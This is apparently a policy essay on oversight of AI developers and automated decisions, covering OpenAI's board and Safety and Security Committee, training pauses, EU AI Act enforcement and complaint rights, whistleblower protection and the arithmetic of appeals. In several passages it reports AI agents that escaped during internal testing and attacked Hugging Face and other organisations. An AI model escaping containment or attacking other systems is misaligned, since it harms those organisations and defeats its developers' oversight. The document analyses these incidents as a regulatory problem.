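### OpenAI's board and its safety committee

A company's own board can have more direct power than any evaluator. In November 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI. The nonprofit's board chose its own members, and most of its directors held no shares in the business. On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Within five days Altman had returned, and all but one of the directors who had voted to dismiss him had agreed to leave.

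The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI and concluded that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that his conduct had not required his removal. The directors had the legal power, considerable independence and, unlike many boards, the will to act. But their decision could hold only if staff stayed, and staff could get jobs elsewhere. Many also stood to gain from a planned share sale that the crisis had put at risk. The board weakened its position by explaining very little, which left employees with no particular reason to take its side.

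OpenAI's directors tried to remove a popular leader, which is harder than delaying a product, so their failure does not show that a board can never stop a company. OpenAI's current arrangements rely on the narrower power to delay a product. In 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the company to restructure on conditions that gave the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the nonprofit's board, the right to require safety measures, including halting a model's release.

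Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, reports that the committee has used this right. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had formally asked for a delay twice and met no resistance. On other occasions, its requests for more data had delayed a model without a formal decision. If management could not have refused, the committee has real authority over releases.

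The campaign doubts that the committee is equipped to use it. The members are part-time, and the campaign found no public evidence that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help them oversee the company. A committee that receives all its information from the developer's managers needs people who can tell whether anything is missing. The committee's independence is also limited. As of September, every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the board of the company it oversees. The restructuring agreements required OpenAI to appoint a second director to the nonprofit alone within a year, but ten months later it had not.

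The committee's power to halt releases may also come too late. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during internal testing, before there was any release to halt. The committee also has the right to approve company actions "relating to safety and security", which could cover testing, but OpenAI has not published the contract that defines those words. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes.

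### Pauses that the developer can end

On 18 August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training while it strengthened its safeguards. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. At the end of that month, Anthropic said that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused work on its most capable models again and said it would resume once it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

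These pauses hurt the companies competitively, and they may have prevented further incidents. But they fail the test for outside authority, because each company decided when to stop, what counted as safe enough and when to start again. Nobody outside the company could have held its executives to the pause if they had changed their minds.

In its Preparedness Framework, a written policy on dangerous capabilities, OpenAI promises to stop further development when a model reaches a "critical" level. The framework was also supposed to specify safeguards for such models before one existed. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI classed its model Astra as critical in cyber operations before it had added those safeguards. The company was therefore deciding what would justify restarting development while development was already paused.

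In May, OpenAI had also published a shorter document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and EU rules. Under SB 53, California's law on advanced AI models, OpenAI faces penalties if it violates this framework. The campaign reads the framework as leaving out the promise to stop. A developer that can choose which of its promises are legally enforceable has a reason to leave out those that would be hardest to keep.

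As with an automatic shut-off, a pause becomes outside authority only if somebody else must agree to the restart.

### The fines against Clearview AI

An order also needs a penalty that the regulator can enforce against the organisation. Clearview AI, an American company, has collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sells searches of them to police forces and other agencies. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The French authority fined it another €5.2 million for ignoring an order to stop collecting pictures of people in France and delete the ones it had. These fines total almost €96 million, and Clearview had largely not paid them when the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria in October 2025.

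The authorities had the legal powers, the evidence and the will to act, but Clearview has no office in the EU and few European assets or customers to lose. European authorities cannot seize assets in New York, and American courts generally do not collect other countries' public fines. The fine is large on paper, but S in the deterrence condition, what detection actually costs the company, is close to zero.

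The Dutch authority has considered holding Clearview's directors personally responsible, and noyb's complaint also targets individuals. A director who faces a criminal penalty may have to avoid travelling to Europe, even if the company never pays a fine. That would put some pressure on directors, but it would not remove anyone's photograph from Clearview's database.

### Europe's powers over AI models

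European regulators can more easily act against a developer with many European customers. The AI Act splits responsibility for halting such a developer between national authorities, which oversee most AI systems, and the European Commission, which oversees *general-purpose models*, the large models that others build products on.

Article 79 of the EU AI Act covers systems that endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. If a national authority finds that such a system breaks the Act, it must require the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall the system, normally within 15 working days. If the company does not act, the authority must provisionally restrict or prohibit the system itself. Other member states and the Commission can object. The power is strong, but most of the rules that a benefits-scoring system could break do not apply until December 2027.

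The European Commission can proceed in stages with general-purpose models. *Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets it request documents and information. *Article 92* lets it evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access, including to source code. *Article 93* then lets it "request" that the developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

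A request from the Commission under Article 93 is legally binding, because the Act allows the Commission to fine a developer that does not carry out the measure. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, 3 per cent is €600 million. Article 93 relies on the threat of a fine, whereas a national authority can impose the ban itself under Article 79.

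The European Commission's investigatory powers under the EU AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Some concerned safety, security and outside evaluation, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In October the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents had attacked other organisations.

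Lawyers immediately disputed whether the Act covered these incidents. The main difficulty, according to Constantin (2026) in *AI must remain under human direction*, is that the agents escaped from tests. On one view, the Act applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that it does not apply during testing, but argued that it begins to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. If the courts reject that argument, the Commission could order a developer to withdraw a finished product but would have little power over testing, the stage at which these incidents happened.

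Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Four months after it gained the power to order developers to restrict or withdraw a model, the Commission had apparently not used it. That is too short a time to show unwillingness, since a careful regulator would want the facts first. But until it issues such an order, nobody knows what the Commission would do if a large American developer refused to comply, particularly as President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

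The table compares the bodies by who controls them and what they can do.

| Body | Who appoints it | Who pays | What it can order | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's DMV | The governor appoints its director | The state | Suspension of driverless permits | Driving without a permit is unlawful |
| European Commission | EU governments and the European Parliament | The EU | Correction, restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | A fine of up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million |
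| Authorities that fined Clearview | National governments or parliaments | The state | Deletion of data and an end to its collection | Further fines, which are hard to collect abroad |
| OpenAI's board in 2023 | The board itself | OpenAI | Dismissal of the chief executive | No penalty for staff who left |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The nonprofit's board | OpenAI | Safety measures, including a halt to a release | The attorneys general could try to enforce the restructuring agreements |
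| Embedded evaluators | The developer | The developer or the evaluator's own funders | Nothing under the announced terms | The evaluator can publish what it could not examine |
| Auditors under the White House accord | The developer | The accord leaves this to the companies | Nothing | No legal penalty |

### The case against strong powers to halt

Regulators can stop the wrong thing. The June 2026 directive to Anthropic concerned only foreign nationals, but everyone lost access to two models as a result. When a regulator halts a model, a hospital or small business that has built its work around it loses it at once, and the regulator may never hear from the people who would have benefited from it.

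An invented calculation shows when a halt is worth the risk. Suppose a regulator suspects that the benefits office's scoring system is faulty. If it is, each further month costs claimants £2 million. If it is sound, suspending it for a month costs the city £500,000 in overpayments. Let q be the probability that the system is faulty. On these figures alone, the regulator should suspend it if

q × £2,000,000 > (1 − q) × £500,000

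which is true whenever q is above 20 per cent. But suppose the suspected fault affects only claims with irregular incomes, and the regulator can suspend the scoring of those claims alone. If a mistaken order of that kind would cost only £50,000, it is justified once q passes about 2.4 per cent. A regulator that can issue limited orders can therefore act earlier, on weaker evidence, than one whose only power is to shut everything down.

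Officials may also be reluctant to order a shutdown because it is so severe, and developers know this, so a smaller penalty that regulators impose more often can deter them more. In the earlier example, a developer saved £100,000 a year by not testing how its system treated irregular incomes. Suppose inspectors have a 50 per cent chance of catching it, and suspension would cost it £10 million. If the regulator suspends only one in a hundred of the offenders it catches, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.01 × £10 million, or £50,000. That is less than the developer saves, so it carries on without testing. If the regulator instead fines 80 per cent of the offenders it catches £400,000 each, the expected loss is £160,000, and testing becomes the cheaper option.

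In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite arrange a regulator's sanctions in a pyramid. Officials start at the base with persuasion, and most cases should end there. If an organisation does not cooperate, they move up to a warning letter, then a civil penalty, then a criminal penalty, and finally suspension or loss of its licence. If it begins to cooperate, they move down again. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that persuasion works better when everybody knows the regulator can reach the top. A company that expects to lose its licence if it keeps resisting has a reason to settle at the warning letter, so a severe power can be effective even if the regulator seldom uses it.

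The DMV followed this pattern with Cruise. In August 2023, after one of Cruise's taxis collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet during the investigation, and Cruise agreed. The DMV suspended the permits only after the more serious collision in October and the dispute over the video. The AI Act's stages also escalate, and the Commission has so far used only the lowest one.

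Gradual escalation works poorly when regulators cannot enforce their heavier penalties. Clearview had no reason to respond to warnings because the authorities could not enforce even their larger fines. Escalation also works poorly when there may be no time for a second step. A regulator can warn a benefits office about poor records and return in six months, but AI agents attacking another company's servers may finish over a weekend. For dangers of that kind, officials need permission to begin with one of their strongest measures, as the DMV's rule on unreasonable risk allows.

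Discretion also creates a risk of *capture*, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. Officials who mostly persuade will spend years in friendly meetings with the same companies, and some may hope to work for them. A captured regulator may also use its power to halt against a newcomer that threatens the companies it favours. Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy is to let a third party, such as a public-interest group, see the information the regulator sees, take part in its negotiations with the company, and bring a case itself if the regulator fails to. For the scoring system, the third party might be an association of claimants with a legal right to see the error rates and to challenge a regulator that left the system running.

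## Who may complain, and who does

Ayres and Braithwaite propose that an association of claimants could challenge a lax regulator, but it could do so only if some court or authority had to admit its complaint. Lawyers call that entitlement *standing*. The rules on standing settle who may complain, about what and against whom. A claimant can meet two of these requirements and still fail on the third. For example, if a rule about training data binds only the software company, a regulator may reject a complaint that names the benefits office.

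American federal courts are strict about who may sue. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency's software had compared names with a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers, and had marked 8,185 people in the lawsuit as possible matches. The Supreme Court let only 1,853 of them claim damages for this, because the agency had sent their reports to lenders or other businesses. The software had marked the other 6,332 in the same way, but their alerts had stayed in the agency's files, and the court held that this was not a concrete injury.

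### From no complaint to anybody's complaint

Under the first draft of the EU's AI Act, published in April 2021, neither people affected by an AI system's decisions nor consumer groups had a right to complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products. Operators had to report faults to developers, who had to report them to the authority. Only those with duties under the draft could challenge the authority's decisions. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, traced these limits to the draft's origins in product-safety law. They concluded that nobody could challenge an authority for enforcing the rules too weakly, although companies could challenge strict enforcement.

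Legislators later added a right to complain. *Article 85* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives it to any person or organisation with grounds to believe that somebody has infringed the Act. The claimant would not have to show that the scoring system had harmed her. A neighbour, trade union or rival software company could also complain.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, admits fewer people but lets them do more. The table compares the two.

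| | AI Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Who may complain to a regulator | Any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach (Article 85) | A person whose own data is at issue (Article 77) |
| About what | A breach of the AI Act | A breach of the GDPR in the handling of that data |
| Against whom | Anyone with duties under the Act, mainly developers and operators | The organisation that decides how to use the data, or one that handles it on that organisation's behalf |
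| Going to court against the regulator | The Act adds no right of its own | Article 78 |
| Going to court against the organisation | The Act adds no right of its own | Article 79 |
| Action by a group | A group may complain in its own name | A nonprofit may act for a person who asks it to, or without being asked where national law allows (Article 80) |

The legislators left out a right to sue because, according to Recital 170 (reproduced by Springlex), EU and national law already provide effective remedies for people harmed by AI systems. That is partly true for the claimant, who can appeal against the cut and use the GDPR, but less true for someone whose only complaint is that a developer skipped a test the AI Act required.

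Representation by a group matters most to people who are afraid to complain or would gain little from it. Under Article 80 of the GDPR, a privacy organisation can collect the evidence, pay the lawyers and put its own name on the complaint. The AI Act is also on the list of laws that approved consumer organisations can enforce in court on behalf of many people at once. This would help customers of a bank whose credit model broke the Act, but probably not the claimant, because those lawsuits are against businesses and she is not the benefits office's customer.

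The right to complain under Article 85 has applied since 2 August 2026, and it remains in the text in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, which incorporates the Digital Omnibus. But because the Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties, most of the rules that the claimant's scoring system could break do not yet bind anyone. She could still allege a practice that the Act already bans, such as certain kinds of social scoring. For now, a data-protection complaint is her better route, because the GDPR applies in full. The Omnibus, as published by EUR-Lex, leaves the GDPR unaffected apart from two provisions on using personal data to develop and test AI.

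### Which regulator, and which form

The AI Act divides complaints between national authorities and the European Commission's AI Office. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, the AI Office supervises most systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, along with systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. A complaint about a chatbot that Google built on its own model would therefore go to the AI Office, while one about the city's scoring system would go to a national authority.

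Individuals and organisations can use the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, and according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, they need no professional connection to the company they complain about. If a complaint concerns a system outside the AI Office's remit, the Office tells the complainant and may pass the complaint on with their consent.

The form excludes complaints that a developer of a general-purpose model has broken Articles 53 to 55, which cover matters such as copyright, dangerous capabilities and serious incidents. Those go through a separate channel, which the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) reserves for companies that build AI systems on someone else's model. Suppose a developer skips a required risk assessment and its model's agents then damage a hospital's computers. Neither form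 is meant for the hospital's complaint unless the hospital also builds products on a general-purpose model. It could still write to the Commission, and an independent scientific panel can alert the AI Office to serious risks, but the hospital would have no standing under the procedure for the rules the developer broke.

A company that does qualify may still hesitate to complain. PPC Land reports that complainants must give their names, that the Commission keeps the personal data in these files for ten years after closing them, and that the developer can gain access to the file to defend itself. A small firm would be complaining openly about a supplier it may be unable to replace.

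### Workday and the question of whom to sue

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's software, and all of them turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1.50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in a federal court in California, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

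According to Pi and colleagues, Workday argued that it only supplied software, that its customers made the hiring decisions, and that employment discrimination law therefore did not apply to it. In July 2024 the judge rejected part of this argument. She held that Workday was not an employment agency but could be liable as the employers' agent if, as Mobley alleged, they had delegated the job of rejecting candidates to it. She wrote that treating software differently from a human decision-maker "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

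The ruling let the case continue but did not decide whether the tools discriminated. In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Workday had told the court that employers used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period concerned. Pi and colleagues listed the case as unresolved in 2026 and thought responsibility had become harder to assign because the alleged harm was spread across so many applicants and employers.

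If Workday had won on this point, Mobley would have had to pursue more than a hundred employers separately. Each could have given its own reasons for rejecting him. None would have had the records to show whether the same tool was rejecting older applicants across employers, because only Workday was in a position to make that comparison.

Other organisations have denied being the right target. Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal that its website's chatbot, which had given a passenger wrong information about fares, was "a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions". The tribunal disagreed. Pi and colleagues also describe objections to where or when a complaint is brought. Clearview AI argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to it because it was based in New York. An Arkansas agency whose algorithm had cut disabled people's home care argued that those affected had to complete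 its appeals process before going to court. Both arguments failed, but the complainants needed lawyers to defeat them.

The software company could tell the claimant that it had only supplied a score, and the benefits office could tell her that the score was only advice. A complaints procedure can avoid this by accepting her complaint against either one and leaving them to divide the blame between themselves. The GDPR does this for compensation. Each organisation responsible for the same unlawful use of data is liable for the whole loss, and one that pays can recover part of the money from the others.

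### Insiders

People inside an organisation, such as caseworkers, can often report harm before anyone outside suspects it, but they can lose their jobs for doing so. The right to complain is of little use to them unless they are protected from retaliation.

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 to reports of breaches of the Act. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 172*, the legislators' reason was that people who report such breaches should have the protection of EU law. The directive covers employees, contractors and suppliers. It protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true, even if they were mistaken. They may report inside the organisation or directly to an authority. The directive protects going to the press only in narrower circumstances, for instance when an authority has failed to act or the danger is imminent.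 Some member states may be late in applying the directive to AI, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

Because the AI Act's high-risk rules have been delayed and do not yet apply, a caseworker in an EU city who reports today that the system penalises irregular incomes may not be reporting a breach of the Act. The caseworker would be safer describing it as a breach of data-protection law, which the directive also covers.

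Staff of the companies that the AI Office supervises can report directly and anonymously to the European Commission through its *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) includes contractors, shareholders and board members among the possible users. The tool opened in November 2025, about eight months before the EU Whistleblower Directive began to protect people who reported breaches of the AI Act. Anyone who used it in the meantime had to rely mainly on anonymity, which is weak protection when only a few people could have known the facts.

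California's SB 53 protects only employees of advanced AI developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a risk that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. SB 53 does not protect contractors or employees in other roles, such as sales, though California's general whistleblower law may protect some of those employees. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

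| Route | Who may use it | Which reports it covers | Who receives them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 87 | People who learn of a breach through their work | Breaches of the AI Act | The organisation's own channel or a public authority |
| AI Office whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a developer the AI Office supervises | Breaches and harmful practices | The AI Office |
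| SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 | The attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate |
| OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy | OpenAI's staff | Suspected breaches of law or company policy | Managers, a hotline or government agencies |

SB 53 protects an employee who tells the attorney general that a model is dangerous, but its list of recipients does not include outside evaluators. An employee who gives the same information to an embedded evaluator would have to find protection elsewhere. This affects the arrangements that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in the autumn of 2026, because evaluators depend on staff who will talk to them.

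Developers' own policies can cover more people and subjects than a statute, but the developer writes the policy, investigates the report and decides whether anybody retaliated. OpenAI published its policy in October 2024. A few months earlier, journalists had revealed that its exit agreements threatened departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. It took that publicity for OpenAI to say it would not enforce those terms.

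### Naming, blaming, claiming

Most people who are entitled to complain never do, and many do not know that they have anything to complain about. In a 1981 article on the origins of legal disputes, William Felstiner, Richard Abel and Austin Sarat described three steps that lead to a complaint. In *naming*, a person recognises that an experience has harmed them. In *blaming*, they attribute the harm to somebody's fault. In *claiming*, they take the grievance to whoever they hold responsible and ask for something to be done. People drop out at each step. In one of the article's examples, some people with cancer who live downwind of a nuclear test site do not know they are ill, and some who know do not connect their illness with the tests.

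The claimant will have no trouble with naming, because her benefit has fallen by a third. Blaming is harder because the letter does not mention the score, so she may assume that she filled in a form wrongly or that the rules have changed. If she does blame the office, she still has to find out where to write, meet the deadline and decide that arguing with the people who pay her rent is worth the risk.

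A rejected job applicant may not get as far as naming, which means recognising that they have been harmed. Applicants are usually rejected, and the email looks the same whether the decision was fair or biased. Someone who never saw the vacancy because an advertising system didn't show it to them has even less to go on, since they don't receive a rejection.

In a survey of about 5,000 American households, Richard Miller and Austin Sarat found that about 72 per cent of people with a substantial grievance raised it with the other party. When the grievance was about discrimination, only 29 per cent did. These people had already identified the harm and blamed somebody for it, so better information alone would not have persuaded all of them to complain.

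### What notice can do

*Notice* means telling a person that an AI system played a part in a decision about them. It mainly helps with blaming. A claimant learns almost nothing from a privacy policy saying that the office "may use automated tools". A letter saying that the system lowered her benefit because her income varied from month to month would let her see the mistake, and including the address and deadline for an appeal would help her make the claim.

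In April 2025 the US federal government replaced its 2024 memorandum on AI. The new memorandum dropped the duty to notify people and the right to opt out of some uses of AI, but Gaikwad and colleagues report that it kept human oversight and appeal. A person can therefore have a way to appeal even though the agency does not have to tell her that AI was involved.

Colorado passed an AI Act in 2024 that would have required companies to tell people when an AI system was a substantial factor in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing, and to give reasons for unfavourable decisions. The legislature delayed the law until June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026, before those duties took effect. Only the attorney general can enforce the replacement, and a person who never receives a notice may not know that she was owed one.

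In the EU, Article 26 of the AI Act will require operators to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. For the claimant's scoring system, this duty starts in December 2027, sixteen months after the right to complain. The GDPR already requires organisations to inform people about significant decisions that they automate entirely. The benefits office could argue that this rule doesn't apply because a caseworker is involved. But in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. An office whose caseworker accepts nearly every proposal is in a similar position.

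Notice also helps only if operators give it, and the search of New York employers' websites turned up very few notices to candidates.

### How many people appeal

Good figures on *use*, the share of entitled people who complain, are scarce for AI, but American health insurance has an unusually large set on appeals. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans within Medicare, the federal programme for older people and some disabled people. They often require doctors to get approval before treatment. KFF, a health-policy research organisation, reported in January 2026 that insurers had received nearly 53 million requests for approval in 2024 and had fully or partly refused about 4.1 million. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5 per cent of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed just over 80 per cent of the decisions that were appealed.

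Insurers reversed about 380,000 of these refusals on appeal, and nobody appealed about 3.6 million others. If only one in ten of those others was mistaken, the mistakes that nobody appealed would be nearly as numerous as the reversals. The figures do not show that 80 per cent of all refusals were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and an insurer may change its decision because the doctor has sent a missing document. They also cover all refusals and do not show how often AI played a part.

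In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, over nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. They allege that the company used its predictions to override doctors and cut off payment for nursing care. They also allege that patients who appealed won more than 90 per cent of the time, and that UnitedHealth kept using the tool because it knew that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders would appeal. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions and, as Pi and colleagues record, describes it as advisory. In February 2025 a judge dismissed several of the claims and let the contract claims proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

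The complaint calls the 90 per cent reversal rate an "error rate", but the patients who appealed were not a random sample. Reading KFF's 80 per cent as an error rate has the same weakness. The alleged appeal rate of 0.2 per cent is also far below KFF's, but the two need not conflict, because KFF counted appeals per refusal across all kinds of treatment, while the lawsuit refers to policyholders and concerns care for people who had often just left hospital.

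### The correction arithmetic

The share of wrong decisions that appeals correct is the share that people appeal multiplied by the share of those appeals that succeed. If the benefits office makes 10,000 wrong cuts in a year, claimants appeal against 1 per cent of them, and 80 per cent of those 100 appeals succeed, then appeals correct 80 cuts. The other 9,920 stand, 9,900 of them because nobody appealed.

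| Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeed | Wrong cuts corrected, of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 90% | 18 |
| 1% | 80% | 80 |
| 1% | 100% | 100 |
| 2% | 80% | 160 |
| 11.5% | 80% | 920 |
| 50% | 80% | 4,000 |

If a tribunal decides four in five appeals correctly, doubling the number of appeals would correct 80 more cuts, while making every decision correct would add only 20. An office could therefore truthfully describe its appeals process as fair and independent while more than 99 per cent of its mistakes went uncorrected.

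On the same numbers, appeals may not make the office more careful. If each wrong cut takes £600 a year from a claimant, the office saves £6 million. It repays £48,000 to the 80 who win, and the hundred appeals cost another £45,500 at the National Audit Office's old estimate of £455 each. The office still keeps about £5.9 million. A wrong cut has a 0.8 per cent chance of reversal, so under the deterrence condition each reversal would have to cost the office more than £75,000 before carelessness stopped saving it money.

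These calculations assume that a successful appeal helps only the person who brought it. If the tribunal's staff noticed that most of the 80 winners had irregular incomes, and somebody then corrected the scoring system, all 10,000 people could benefit.

### Fire alarms and police patrols

In an influential 1984 article, Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued that the US Congress supervised federal agencies mainly by relying on other people's complaints. They were answering critics who said Congress neglected its duty of oversight because it carried out few systematic inspections. They compared inspecting a sample of an agency's work for violations to a police patrol. Congress, they argued, mostly preferred "fire alarms", which are rules that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy. Legislators could then concentrate on the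 problems people had reported.

They argued that this took less effort from Congress and was probably more effective. A patrol spends time on decisions that bother nobody and covers only a small sample, so it can miss violations that the people affected would have reported. Complaints also show legislators what a vague law means in practice. The theory fits the Gujarat inspection trial, in which extra random visits added little to the regulator's targeted ones.

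The argument holds even if few people complain, because one complaint can be enough. Max Schrems, an individual Facebook user, complained to the Irish data protection authority, and his case led the EU's Court of Justice to strike down the main agreement for sending Europeans' data to the United States. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius cite the case as an example of complaints developing the law where regulators were reluctant to confront powerful technology companies.

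The more people a fault harms, the more likely it is that at least one of them will complain. If each person harmed has an independent 1 per cent chance of complaining, a fault that harms 500 people has about a 99 per cent chance of producing at least one complaint, while a fault that harms 50 has only about a 40 per cent chance. But if nobody can tell that anything has happened, nobody will complain, however many people are harmed.

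Harm from AI systems often goes unnoticed by the people it affects. Suppose a hiring tool invites half of the men and 30 per cent of equally qualified women to interview. Rejected women and men receive the same email, and no applicant can compare the rates for the two groups to detect the discrimination. Small losses can also go unreported, even when people notice them. If a faulty pricing system overcharges 200,000 customers by £2 a month, it takes £400,000 a month from them, but hardly anyone will spend an evening on a complaint to recover £2.

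A patrol can find errors that no claimant has noticed. Suppose the benefits office makes 100,000 cuts a year and 10,000 of them are wrong. An inspector who picks 100 at random can expect to find about ten errors, and the chance of finding none is roughly one in 38,000. If a proper check takes 25 minutes, all 100 take about 42 hours. That is far less work than leaving thousands of claimants to discover the errors separately, and the checks would also show which kinds of claim the system gets wrong.

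Patrols usually miss rare faults, even severe ones. If only ten of the 100,000 cuts were so large that families lost their homes, a sample of 100 would have about a 1 per cent chance of including any of them. Those families would know what had happened to them, and if each had an even chance of complaining, at least one complaint would be almost certain. McCubbins and Schwartz are right that complaints work better than patrols for this kind of harm, provided that the families have standing and somebody reads their complaints.

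Complaints can also misdirect inspectors, because a regulator that visits only the organisations it hears about will spend its time on the problems of people who know their rights and have time to complain. McCubbins and Schwartz anticipated this objection and replied that even disadvantaged groups often had spokesmen, and that Congress sometimes passed laws to help poorly organised groups press their grievances. Claimants' associations and rights to representation do work in this way, and Pi and colleagues describe public-interest groups that took up harms too diffuse for any individual to pursue. But a group also has to learn of a harm before it can act, which may mean comparing thousands of decisions using records that the operator holds.

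Under Article 77 of the amended AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, an equality body or another authority that protects fundamental rights can obtain such records about a high-risk system through the market surveillance authority. If the records don't show whether somebody has broken the law, the body can ask the market surveillance authority to test the system. Three letters from shift workers could then lead to a test on a thousand invented claims that differ only in how regular the claimant's income is. Until the high-risk duties begin, though, developers and operators need not produce most of the documents that such a body would ask for.

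## Whether a complaint must be examined and answered

Three letters from shift workers can lead to a test of the scoring system only if somebody treats them as complaints. A benefits office that has to accept a claimant's letter can still do nothing with it. A clerk might file it as "customer feedback", thank the claimant for her views and close the matter. She had standing to complain and used it, but her letter got no *uptake*, because nobody treated it as a complaint.

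### From Austin's "uptake" to duties on the receiver

The word "uptake" comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that people do things by speaking, such as promising, betting and warning. He thought some of these acts succeed only if the hearer recognises them for what they are. In a passage quoted in *An empirical investigation of intuitions about uptake* (2023), he says that he has not warned an audience unless it hears him and takes his words "in a certain sense". If an actor notices real smoke and shouts "Fire!", an audience that thinks the shout is part of the play has not taken it as a warning. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, someone who offers to bet $100 on the result of an election and finds no taker has only tried to bet.

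Philosophers disagree about how many acts work like this. William Alston held that he could tell someone the dean was coming to dinner even if they did not hear him, while Maximilian de Gaynesford thought Alston would only have tried to. Lay people given similar scenarios in the 2023 study leaned towards saying that the act had happened anyway, most strongly for refusing and least for promising. Most people would probably also say that the claimant has complained, whatever the clerk did with her letter. But a complaint, like a bet, is meant to place the other side under an obligation, and the office has no obligation if her letter is filed as feedback.

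The law can avoid this dispute by specifying when a complaint counts as one, whatever the recipient makes of it. It also has to require more than Austin did. His uptake is a matter of understanding, and an official can understand a complaint perfectly and ignore it. Here, uptake involves four duties:

1. register the complaint;
2. examine it;
3. give a decision with reasons;
4. accept review of that decision by somebody else.

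Without a registration date and reference number, a claimant cannot prove that the office is late in replying, and nobody can count the complaints it never answered. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) cites a survey of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a platform's moderation of their content. Users often had no instructions on how to appeal, and some complained that they never received a response.

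A proper examination may have to go beyond the factors the system used. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* recommends giving people the right to raise any factor relevant to the legal test, including those the automated process left out. If the legal question is whether a claimant's income over the year was within the limit, a reviewer who only confirms that the software calculated her score of 86 correctly has not examined her complaint.

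The decision must also respond to what the complainant wrote. A reply such as "We have reviewed your case and our decision stands" gives her nothing to challenge on appeal. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) proposes short, plain-language letters giving reasons for decisions that have serious consequences, and an impartial second look with a published timetable. Abiri argues that people accept authority partly because they can follow its reasons and challenge them, so even an accurate system can seem arbitrary to those it governs.

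None of this entitles the claimant to win. If an official checks her payslips, finds that her income was over the limit and explains why, she has had full uptake, even though she still has less money. Review by someone else protects her against an official who goes through the same steps carelessly.

### Four designs for a right to contest

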